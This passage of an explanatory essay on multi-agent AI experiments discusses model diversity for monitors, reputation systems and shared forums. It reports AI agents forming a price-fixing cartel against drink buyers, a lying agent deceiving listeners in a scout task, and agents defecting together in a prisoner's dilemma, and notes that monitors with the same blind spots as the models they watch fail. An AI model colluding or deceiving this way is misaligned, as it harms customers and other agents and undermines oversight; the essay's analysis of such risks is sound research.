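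The benefit depends on how different the models are. If the second model makes the same mistake on half of the payments that the first gets wrong, the majority is wrong again, on 5% of payments. Some overlap is likely because developers train on similar text and use similar methods. The second model also has to be good enough, since earlier tests of mixed teams often replaced strong agents with weaker ones and got worse results. Anderson recommends using different model families especially for monitors, the models that watch other models for misconduct. That seems the best place to start, because a monitor is of little use if it has the same blind spots as the model it watches.

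Whether sellers fix prices depends more on how each model behaves than on how varied the models are. Models from three developers formed the July cartel. But a seller that refuses to join, as GPT-5.5 did every time it was invited, can make a cartel unprofitable for the rest if customers can easily switch to it.

### Reputations and forums

A reputation would let agents treat a source according to its record. With a shared record of past errors, new listeners in the scout task would have a warning about the liar before it fooled them. But a reputation works only if the source has to keep its identity, because an agent that can restart under a new name loses nothing from a bad record. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market without any record. It may make sense to attach part of the record to the model as well as to the individual agent, because a lie by one copy is evidence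 about the others.

Reputation can also help sellers fix prices. If every seller could see that Sol had broken its agreement at $2.14, rivals would be less likely to trust it next time, so Sol would have a reason to keep its word. This would help the cartel at the expense of people buying drinks. A market operator should therefore try to prevent records of who honours private price agreements, even though records of honest reports are useful.

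Shared forums can also help or harm. Anthropic suggests that agents could use one to agree on common practices. This should work for branch names and queues, where everyone gains from taking turns and no outsider loses. Anthropic adds that success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Its own experiments give reasons for caution. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could talk but still defected together, and the cartel in the pricing game relied on a channel between the agents.

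A forum also does little to bring out hidden facts if agents start with their opinions. Each agent could instead post everything it knows before any of them states a preference. Anthropic's task would be a good way to test this with three sets of groups: one that talks freely, one that must list its facts first, and one that lists its facts and also sees which of them came from a single member. If listing the facts brought the weaker models close to the lone agent's score, the problem would mainly be that agents leave facts out. If it didn't, the agents would be hearing the decisive facts and still voting with the majority.
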